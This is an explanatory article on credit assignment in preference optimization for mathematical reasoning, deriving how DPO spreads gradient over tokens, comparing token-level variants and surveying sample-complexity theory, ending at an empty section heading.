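# Token-Level and Whole-Response Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning

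## How preference training spreads credit over a solution

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds one prompt and two responses, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Early applications included dialogue and summarization, where people judged which response was better. In mathematics, a short program can do this instead, since most practice problems come with a known answer and the program only has to compare it with the last line of each response.

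That check returns one verdict for the whole solution, even though a solution can run to hundreds of words and a single mistake in the middle may have determined the result. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a solution made its final answer right or wrong. Whole-response training, which some papers call sequence-level training, puts one label on each complete solution. Token-level training varies the signal within a solution. What this finer signal could add depends on how the single label already affects each token, which we can derive exactly with a little algebra.

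### Tokens, pairs and the reference model

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words, numerals, punctuation marks. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response $y$ with $T$ tokens is therefore a product,

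$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

A preference pair consists of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. For mathematics, researchers often generate both with the model itself. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Such labels are imprecise because, as Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PORT*, a rejected response can contain useful reasoning steps and a preferred one can contain small errors.

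Training starts with two copies of a model that developers have usually already fine-tuned on good example responses. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of one copy, $\pi_\theta$, and keeps the other, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, frozen. A token's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is positive if training has made the token more probable and negative if less probable.

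### The DPO loss

Before 2023 the standard way to learn from comparisons had two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward $r(x,y)$. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

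Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both stages. The method, DPO for short, starts from the fact that the problem above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards reward:

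$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\rho^*+\beta\log Z(x)$. Here $\rho^*$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model. The next step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that one response beats another is $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward counts. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, and what remains is a loss that a computer can evaluate directly:

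$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l).$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the whole chosen response, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio of the rejected response is $\rho_l$. Training averages the loss over all pairs. The loss falls as the margin, $m$, grows. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while the chosen solution becomes less probable, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

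DPO takes a few lines of code to implement, which explains much of its popularity. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists the open model Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models whose developers still used DPO or a mixture containing it. He thinks DPO leads to a solid model, but that laboratories with more engineering capacity can get higher peak performance by other means.

### One factor for every token

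Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so does the margin. Write $a_t$ for the log-ratio at position $t$, which is the token's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin is then

$$m=\beta\left[\sum_t a_t^{w}-\sum_t a_t^{l}\right].$$

The gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the parameters, follows in two steps. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of each $a_t$ is just that of $\log\pi_\theta$. The chain rule then gives

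$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{w}\mid x,y_{<t}^{w})-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{l}\mid x,y_{<t}^{l})\right].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each token of the chosen solution gets the factor $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and each token of the rejected solution gets $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. The size of this factor varies between pairs but is the same for every token in a pair. It lies between 0 and $\beta$, close to $\beta$ when the model ranks the pair wrong by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair right by a wide margin.

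Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that an equal factor does not mean an equal effect. A token's contribution also depends on the text before it and on parameters that all tokens share. Part of the difference comes from the token's current probability, $p$. A model computes a raw score for each candidate token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$. With a factor of 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.025 on that score, while one at 0.99 gets 0.0005. DPO therefore already treats tokens unequally, but this inequality comes from the model's confidence, not from the label.

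### A worked example: 17 × 6 + 5

In this example, the problem is 17 × 6 + 5, the chosen solution is "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 = 107", and the rejected solution is "17 × 6 = 112, 112 + 5 = 117". Each solution has eleven tokens, counting each number, each symbol and the comma as one token, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and the margin are zero, and $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The factor is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for every token.

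| Part of the solution | Chosen | Rejected | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 6 =" | +0.05 per token | −0.05 per token | Exact cancellation |
| "102" against "112" | +0.05 | −0.05 | Favours the right product |
| ", 102 + 5 = 107" against ", 112 + 5 = 117" | +0.05 per token | −0.05 per token | No exact cancellation, because the earlier text differs |

The gradients from the shared opening cancel because its tokens follow the same text in both responses, so their gradients are identical and enter with opposite signs. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive this in *TAB-PO* for structured data records, and the algebra is the same for arithmetic. They also note that if the model is unreliable somewhere in the shared opening, DPO gives it no direct help there.

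This protection ends where the two solutions first differ. The plus signs after "112" and "102" follow different text, so their gradients need not match. In the rejected solution, the tokens "+ 5 = 117" each carry −0.05, the same as the mistaken "112". The addition is correct given the wrong product, but training still lowers its probability. The loss alone does not determine whether this harms the model's addition on other problems. The chosen solution raises the probability of "107" after "102 + 5 =", and how far the two effects offset each other depends on how the network shares parameters between the two sums.

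Training changes the size of the factor, but every token still has the same factor. Suppose that after some steps the log-ratios add up to +4 over the chosen solution and −6 over the rejected one. The margin is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the factor has shrunk to 0.1 × $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.027, for all 22 tokens. Eight of the 22 terms cancel, and two of the other fourteen are at the point where the solutions diverge.

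Longer responses contain far more of this material. In a large set of dialogue pairs, Saini and colleagues found that 69 token types, such as "the" and the comma, made up 55.1% of all response tokens. Mathematical text will have a different mix, but it also contains many commas and equals signs that have little to do with whether the solution is right.

### Rollouts, success probability and advantage

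Researchers usually use rollouts to test whether "112" decided the result and "+" did not. They cut the solution off after a token, have the model generate a new ending, and check whether it reaches the right answer. The share of rollouts that do estimates the success probability, which is the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that partial solution. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, ran 64 rollouts at each position they evaluated, as Lin and colleagues did at each token of the wrong solutions they studied. With 64 rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is still about 0.06 when the true probability is one half.

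*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the advantage of a token as $A=Q-V$, where $V$ is the expected future reward from the text so far and $Q$ is the expected future reward once the token is added. If the only reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage is the change in the probability of success when the token is added.

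To see the contrast with DPO, suppose that 80% of rollouts succeed from "17 × 6 =" but only 5% succeed once "112" follows, because the model occasionally corrects the error. The advantage of "112" is then −0.75. The comma, the repeated "112" and the tokens "+ 5 =" change little, so their advantages are close to zero, and "117" removes most of the remaining chance of success. DPO nonetheless multiplies the gradient of each of these seven tokens by the same −0.05. Online reinforcement learning can also assign credit uniformly. GRPO, a widely used method that scores sampled solutions against others for the same problem, gives every token in a solution the same advantage. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) sets out to remove this uniformity.

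### Four meanings of "token-level"

Researchers attach the label "token-level" to at least four different changes, and some of them leave the problem with "+ 5 = 117" untouched.

**Pairs that differ at one token.** Here the change is in the data. The prompt and the shared opening "17 × 6 =" become context, the chosen response is the single token "102", and the rejected response is the single token "112". Ko and colleagues train on pairs of this kind with the ordinary DPO loss, applied to those two tokens alone:

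$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^{w}\mid x,c_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^{w}\mid x,c_{<t})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^{l}\mid x,c_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^{l}\mid x,c_{<t})}\right).$$

The symbols $c^{w}$ and $c^{l}$ are the two candidate tokens, and $c_{<t}$ is the solution up to that point. The pair no longer includes the correct addition after the slip. However, this approach requires finding the position and a better token to put there. Ko and colleagues searched the model's ten most probable candidates at each such position and ran 64 rollouts for each candidate.

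Step-level training, where a step is a line or sentence of the solution, lies between this and whole-response training. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes the best-known version, Step-DPO, as finding the first incorrect step of a wrong solution and contrasting a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct prefix. In the example, the pair would be "17 × 6 = 102" and "17 × 6 = 112". With a step this short, everything but the last token cancels, so the result matches the one-token pair. A wordier step doesn't match it, because the equal factor still applies to every token in the step after the two versions diverge.

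**Token weighting** keeps the pair whole and multiplies each token's log-ratio by a number $w_t$ before adding them up. The factor for a token becomes $\beta w_t\sigma(-m')$, where $m'$ is the weighted margin. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) derives a gradient of this form. At the start of training, $m'$ is zero whatever the weights are. If "112" has weight 1 and each token of "+ 5 = 117" has weight 0.2, their factors in the rejected solution are −0.05 and −0.01. The correct addition still loses some probability, but less than it would without the weights.

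Where the weights go matters as well as how large they are. Lin and colleagues weight only the rejected solution, using $1-s_t$, where $s_t$ is a score between 0 and 1 that is low at tokens likely to have caused the failure. As a result, the contributions from the two solutions no longer cancel over their shared opening. Suppose $s_t$ is 0.6 at the token "17" and $\beta$ is still 0.1. The chosen side contributes +0.05 and the rejected side contributes −0.05 × 0.4 = −0.02, for a net upward push of 0.03. Zhu and colleagues instead give each position one weight that both solutions share, so the contributions over the opening still cancel. A token with a weight of zero stays in the text that later tokens follow, and its probability can still shift through the shared parameters.

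**A reward for each token.** Text generation can be treated as a chain of decisions, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) proved in *From r to Q* that a model trained with plain DPO can be read this way, with $\beta a_t$ acting as the reward for token $t$. Training still uses the whole-response loss with its equal factors, and the token rewards are a by-product that one can inspect afterwards.

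It is less clear how sharply those rewards pick out errors. In the same paper, the trained model's token rewards single out both of the mistakes planted in a summary of a job negotiation. But *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows DPO's rewards staying nearly uniform across tokens on a task of arranging five numbers in descending order, though they dipped at several wrong tokens. Both are illustrations on chosen examples, and neither involves a calculation of several steps. Other methods take token rewards from an outside source, such as a separately trained model, which does change the training signal.

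**A per-token penalty for leaving the reference model.** Ordinary DPO derives from a penalty on the whole response. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this kind of penalty does not effectively prevent extreme changes at single tokens. When $\beta$ was small, the probabilities of a small subset of tokens changed greatly. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng et al.) adds a term that compares the next-token distributions of the trained and reference models at every position. The term sums the KL divergences over each response and adds the difference between the two responses to the margin. The preference label still covers the complete response, and the added term does not depend on where the mistake is. It controls drift from the reference model, but would treat a slip in multiplication like any other token.

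A penalty that varies by position acts much like a weight. *Se-DPO* (2026) lets the penalty strength $\beta_t$ differ between tokens and shows that each token's log-ratio then enters the loss with weight $\beta/\beta_t$. Halving the penalty at "112" doubles that token's weight. In either form, the hard part is knowing that "112" is the token to single out.

### The test sets

Most of the experiments report accuracy on a few public problem sets. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 7,473 in its training set. GSM1K is a newer set in the same style, so its questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection, and Lin and colleagues note that its spread of subjects and difficulty matches that of the full test set. AIME is a harder yearly US competition. The 2025 edition used by Ko and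 colleagues has 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on MATH500. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, solved 56.4% of GSM8K and 16.8% of MATH500 before they trained it further.

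## Theory: what whole-response labels can and cannot teach

Whole-response labels contain some information about single tokens, even though DPO applies the same factor to every token of a solution. Over many training pairs, DPO lowers the probability of a token that appears mostly in wrong solutions, as the mistaken "112" might, more often than it raises it. Theorists have tried to work out how much information about single tokens these labels contain, and how many labelled solutions a learner needs to extract it.

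### DPO as a Q-function

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, treats text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$, which can earn a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$. When mathematical responses are graded by checking the answer, every token before the last normally earns 0, and the last earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

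The aim is the same as in ordinary DPO: high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. Let $Q^*(s,y)$ be the best achievable future reward, net of penalties, once token $y$ follows text $s$, and let $V^*(s)$ be the same quantity before the choice of token. The best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing the next token, is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,y)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{y}e^{Q^*(s,y)/\beta}.$$

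The Q-function is called soft because $V^*$ is a smoothed version of the maximum over tokens. A language model also turns its raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. So the scores of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward may be very strange. DPO adjusts the scores until the corresponding reward agrees with the preference labels.

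The link back to rewards comes from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the state after it. Combined with the formula above, it gives the log-ratio $a_t$ of each token at the optimum:

$$\beta a_t=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

A token's scaled log-ratio is its own reward plus the change in value that it causes. Adding this up over a solution produces a telescoping sum. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last token is zero, so

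$$\beta\sum_t a_t=\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_0).$$

The last term depends only on the problem, so it is the same for both solutions in a pair and cancels in the margin, leaving the difference in total reward. The loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss, so DPO is consistent with rewards for single tokens even though it was derived for whole responses.

The problem 17 × 6 + 5 shows what this means for assigning credit to tokens. Suppose again that the reference model succeeds 80% of the time from "17 × 6 =" and 5% of the time once "112" follows. When the reward comes only at the end, the value of a partial solution is $V^*=\beta\log(p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's success probability from that point. At $\beta=1$, the value falls from 0.865 to 0.082 when "112" appears. The scaled log-ratio of "112" is −0.782, and those of the remaining tokens in the wrong solution sum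 to −0.082. "112" therefore receives about 90% of the negative credit at the optimum, even though the label covers only the whole response.

The split depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the same calculation gives −0.28 for "112" and −0.70 for what follows. With such a weak penalty, the best policy would exploit the 5% chance of correcting the slip, so the slip receives less negative credit than the failure to correct it. Rollouts would measure an advantage of −0.75 at both values of $\beta$. DPO's implicit credit resembles this advantage only when $\beta$ is large compared with the reward.

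### Representing the right credit and finding it

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any reward over tokens, up to potential shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward for any function $\Phi$ of the text so far. These additions telescope, so they change neither the preferences nor the best policy. A reward of 1 at the end and a reward given gradually for progress can therefore produce the same preference labels.

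In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues write that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one, and they call for large-scale study beyond their qualitative examples. Despite these caveats, the paper is sometimes taken to settle the question of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, suggests that it may be a "free" byproduct of alignment training.

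For a single pair, the loss depends only on the margin. Lowering the log-ratio of "112" by one unit changes the margin exactly as much as lowering that of "117" by the same amount, so both changes have the same effect on the loss. Other samples, such as a solution that contains "112" but later corrects it, can determine which change is right. With unlimited pairs covering every possible solution, only one policy fits the data, and every token has one correct log-ratio. A real dataset has at most a few dozen solutions per problem, and the network's shared parameters determine the log-ratios that these leave undetermined.

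The amount of data needed to infer token-level rewards from whole-response labels depends on how the learner represents rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with the older two-stage method, which trains a separate reward model first, on a task where only $k$ out of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ samples, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reach order $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, these are $10{,}000/n$ and about $92/n$, ignoring constants. The tokens that decide a mathematical solution may be sparse in a similar sense, but the proof uses a linear model and does not cover that case. DPO can also do better than the two-stage method if the reward model is too limited to express the true reward.

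Another weakness is that rewards read from log-ratios, as in DPO, can depend too much on surface wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six language models as reward models both this way and with a separate output for the reward. The log-ratio versions relied more on surface wording and usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately, though they did as well or better when the test moved to mathematics or code. The paper's analysis of training suggests this happens because raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a reworded version unchanged, or even lower it. A model could therefore learn that one wording of a mistake is bad without learning much about the mistake.

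The same paper shows that a model can learn to rank responses without learning to produce correct ones. The researchers trained a model on pairs in which only the chosen response was a route through every point of a graph and back to the start. After training, the model's log-ratio was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a correct route when asked for one. In principle, a mathematics model could likewise reach a very low DPO loss and distinguish right solutions from wrong ones by their log-ratios, yet solve few additional problems.

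Implicit credit also changes during training. In *Se-DPO*, where a small network recomputes token weights throughout training, only 33.6% of the tokens whose weights ranked in the top fifth early on were still there at the end. This result comes from general dialogue data, but it suggests that credits read from a partly trained model are provisional.

### Outcome labels with good coverage

Other theoretical work concerns what any learner could achieve, whether or not it uses DPO's loss. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant situations.

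Their proof gives a recipe. Take solutions with known total rewards and find the step rewards whose sums match those totals best, using least squares. Then treat the fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them and run any method that needs step feedback. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated performance satisfies, with high probability,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

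Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, $H$ is the number of steps, and $n$ is the number of labelled solutions. $C(\pi)$ measures coverage, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The candidates must include the true reward function.

An error of +0.3 on an early step could cancel an error of −0.3 on a later one, so it is not obvious that this works. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same intermediate state. If many beginnings and endings meet at that state, an early error would have to cancel against an error in every ending, and the data rule out most such coincidences.

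Coverage, $C$, is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the policy to how often it occurs in the data. For example, suppose a response has ten steps with two options each, the data chose at random, and the policy always takes the first option. If the state records only the step number, the policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the data did, so $C=2$. The whole sequence has probability 1 under the policy and 1/1,024 in the data, a ratio of 1,024. The theorem's bound depends on $C$ rather than on this whole-sequence ratio, which earlier analyses often used.

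This advantage largely disappears for text. The state contains every earlier token, so different openings never lead to the same state, and the ratio at the tenth step is again 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for a model that generates text token by token, their condition essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions. Their tighter bounds apply to settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same position.

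The ratio need not be large in practice, though. Suppose the target policy is the reference model restricted to its own correct solutions. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, each correct solution becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the ratio is $1/p$. The ratio is about 1.7 for a problem the model solves 60% of the time and 1,000 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. The simplest form of the theorem requires coverage of every candidate policy, but a more cautious algorithm in the same paper requires coverage of only the best one.

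### What a polynomial factor can hide

To keep the error in the bound constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$, by a factor of 1,000 for ten steps and 27 million for 300 tokens counted as steps. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may need a far smaller $n$.

In a similar setting where each step can earn a reward of up to 1, Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy requires on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions with outcome labels, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with step labels. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $H$. It arises even in a chain with two options per step and nothing else to learn, so it comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one number. A ten-step problem would need ten times as many labelled solutions with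 outcome labels, which is a large difference in practice but still counts as equivalence in the sense of the theorem.

A related gap appears for verifiers, models that judge whether a chain of reasoning is sound. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ratio between outcome and step labels that grows in proportion to chain length divided by its logarithm, and reports a measured 6.7-fold difference on chains of 20 steps.

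Learning from preferences takes somewhat more data than learning from scores. Ren and Xie find that the amount needed depends on length in the same way for both, up to constants that depend on the comparison model. In the DPO version of the theorem by Jia and colleagues, the error bound contains a factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the range of the total reward. This factor is about 7 for a range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5.

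These results assume that the total reward is a sum over steps. The reward for a mathematical solution is more like a product, since one uncorrected error can spoil the answer. For product rewards, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ solutions for $H$ steps, even when step-level coverage is at most 2. In the problems they construct, only one hidden sequence of choices succeeds, so nearly every label is a failure. With 30 steps, their lower bound requires about 270 million solutions to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth.

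This is consistent with the earlier theorem. If the state records past errors, the final reward depends only on the last state and counts as a sum of per-step rewards, but coverage worsens to about $2^H$. If the state omits past errors, coverage looks excellent, but the reward is no longer such a sum. Learning is difficult in both cases because the data contain almost no successes.

Generating fresh data does not always help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that learning from outcomes alone is nearly equivalent to learning from step rewards, up to a factor of about $H$, when a suitable coverage condition holds. But it also constructs problems that a learner can solve efficiently with step rewards and only with exponentially many attempts from outcomes alone.

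### The critical horizon

The most pessimistic bounds for long chains come from Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, which treats production lines and reasoning chains together. The model there is a chain of meanings instead of tokens: two phrasings of the same partial proof count as one state. Each further step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, because both can lead to the same places. A contraction rate $\eta<1$ bounds the share of the difference that survives a step. To tell from outcomes whether step $t$ of $H$ was sound, with total error at most $\epsilon$, a learner needs

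$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

samples, where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two cases were at step $t$. The requirement grows exponentially with the distance to the answer. Turned around, the formula gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance at which a given amount of data can still identify a faulty step. With $\Delta^2=0.1$ and a million samples it is about 110 steps for $\eta=0.9$ and 32 for $\eta=0.7$. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps even at the milder rate.

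Emadi states that this setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage worsens exponentially with length. This is a fair account of the difference, but it does not establish which setting real mathematics training resembles. That depends on $\eta$, which Emadi does not measure for a language model. The value of 0.7 in the paper's reasoning example comes from an invented table of transitions between "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". The direct test of the decay used synthetic chains built so that the bound holds exactly.

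### A ten-step calculation

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each independently has a 5% chance of a fatal error. The model succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}=0.599$. Once the first step is right, that probability rises to $0.95^9=0.630$, so the advantage of a correct first step is 0.031.

The outcome of any single attempt is far noisier than that. It is 1 or 0, and with a mean of 0.630 its standard deviation is about 0.48. The average of $n$ attempts has a standard error of $0.48/\sqrt n$, which equals the advantage when

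$$n=\frac{0.630\times0.370}{0.0315^2}\approx 235.$$

At that point the signal only equals the noise. Getting a signal twice as large as the noise takes about 940 attempts, and both figures assume that the baseline of 0.599 is already known. Later steps need fewer attempts. The ninth needs only 21 because little can go wrong after it.

Errors are much easier to detect than good steps. If the first step is wrong, every continuation fails. If it is sound, five rollouts in a row fail only 0.7% of the time, so five failures are strong evidence of an error in that step. A whole-response label can't identify the faulty step this way, because it marks only the whole solution as wrong, and the first step is responsible in just 12.5% of cases.

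Lengthening the chain shows where the competing theorems apply. The table gives the number of attempts needed for the signal to equal the noise at the first step, under two assumptions about how error rates change as the chain gets longer.

| Steps | Each step still fails 5% of the time | Overall success stays at 0.599 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 235 | 235 |
| 100 | 64,000 | 25,000 |
| 200 | 10.8 million | 101,000 |

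In the middle column, each extra step eventually multiplies the requirement by 1/0.95. This is the exponential growth that Emadi describes, with 0.95 as the chain's contraction rate. In the right-hand column, the requirement grows with the square of the length, which is the kind of polynomial growth that Jia and colleagues allow.

Preference training on mathematics mostly belongs in the right-hand column, because a pair needs at least one correct solution. At a 5% error rate, the model would solve a 200-step problem about once in 28,500 attempts. Lin and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, and even at a success rate of one in a thousand, 94% of such batches would contain no correct solution and yield no pair. The exponential barrier therefore mainly causes missing data on hard problems. On the remaining problems, the first step still requires hundreds of attempts, more than a batch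 of 64 supplies, so anything DPO learns about an early step must come largely from similar steps in other problems.

The calculation ignores that models sometimes correct errors, that steps differ in difficulty, and that a slip on one problem makes a slip on a similar one more likely. Correction makes an early error affect the outcome less, so the error is harder to detect from the outcome. Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect, because a step with a 50% failure rate has a large advantage when it succeeds, and a few attempts reveal that advantage.

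### Advantages as process rewards

If outcome labels are too noisy to reveal a step's credit, one can estimate that credit with rollouts and use it as a reward. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy can supply the rollouts, because maximizing the sum of that policy's advantages leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward.

For text, the reason is again telescoping. Each advantage is a change in success probability, so the advantages along a solution add up to the final result minus the success probability at the start. In the ten-step example, every right solution totals 0.401 and every wrong one −0.599, regardless of which steps get the credit. Rollouts from a different model would assign the credit differently, but the totals would still differ from the outcomes only by a constant. Estimates from real rollouts contain errors, and the guarantee weakens as the number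 of steps grows or coverage worsens.

Using the success probability itself as the reward at each step, a common shortcut, has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where it leads to a policy that falls short of the best one by at least 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose two five-step solutions start with a success probability of 0.6. The wrong solution has a probability of 0.8 after each of the first four steps and 0 after the last, for a total reward of 3.2. The right solution has 0.5 after each of the first four steps and 1 after the last, for a total of 3.0. The wrong solution scores higher because its first four steps have higher success probabilities. If the reward is instead the advantage, which is the change in success probability at each step, the totals are −0.6 for the wrong solution and 0.4 for the right one.

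Counting correct steps has a similar flaw. Emadi points out that a model with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 out of 100 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. In a small illustration with 50 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, an automatic check rated at least 80% of the steps correct in eight solutions that had the wrong answer. It found no faulty steps in six of them because it checked the arithmetic and could not detect a misread problem.

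### What a token weight does to the optimum

The theorem about advantages concerns rewards that a learner sums and maximizes. Many token-level methods instead use such scores to weight log-ratios inside the DPO loss, where they behave differently from rewards.

A response of one token shows this most clearly. Let the candidates be "102" and "112", with log-ratios $a_w$ and $a_l$, and give both the weight $w$. The margin is $\beta w(a_w-a_l)$. If "102" wins a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=q$, which means

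$$a_w-a_l=\frac{1}{\beta w}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The weight appears only in the product $\beta w$, so a weight of 2 has exactly the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Take $\beta=1$, $q=0.9$ and a reference model that favours "102" by 4 to 1:

| Weight | Initial push on the log-ratios | Odds of "102" over "112" at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 324 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 36 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 12 to 1 |

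A larger weight on a token speeds up training at first but shrinks the final change, because a smaller change is enough to produce the required margin. When the correct answer wins every comparison, as it does with an answer check, there is no finite optimum and the odds keep growing. Even then, a heavily weighted token changes more than a lightly weighted one early in training, but has changed less in total if training runs long enough.

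This conflicts with *Se-DPO*'s reading of a larger weight as a weaker penalty. The paper's formula for the optimal reward multiplies the log-ratio by the penalty strength, so halving the penalty should halve the weight, not double it. The paper describes its loss as an approximation because some normalizing terms don't cancel once two solutions diverge, but the reversal remains even in a one-token response, where those terms do cancel. The method may still work well, but its gains would have to come from faster movement at the chosen tokens, not from a looser penalty.

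In longer responses, differences between weights also affect how the change is divided among tokens. Suppose two tokens must together produce a margin of 1, with $\beta=1$, and their log-ratios can move independently. With equal weights of 1, gradient descent from zero moves each log-ratio by 0.5. With weights of 1 and 0.2, it moves the first by 0.96 and the second by 0.19. Doubling both of the equal weights only halves each movement to 0.25, as doubling $\beta$ would.

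A weighted method can therefore beat plain DPO either because it directs change to better tokens or because its weights have the same effect as a better value of $\beta$. *Se-DPO* scales its weights to average 1 within each response, which keeps the total weight equal to plain DPO's. Lin and colleagues' weights all lie between 0 and 1 and apply only to the rejected solution, so they also weaken the overall push to lower its probability. Telling the two explanations apart requires tuning $\beta$ for both methods or running a control that randomly shuffles the same weights among the tokens.

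## Observed effects of whole-response training on similar solutions

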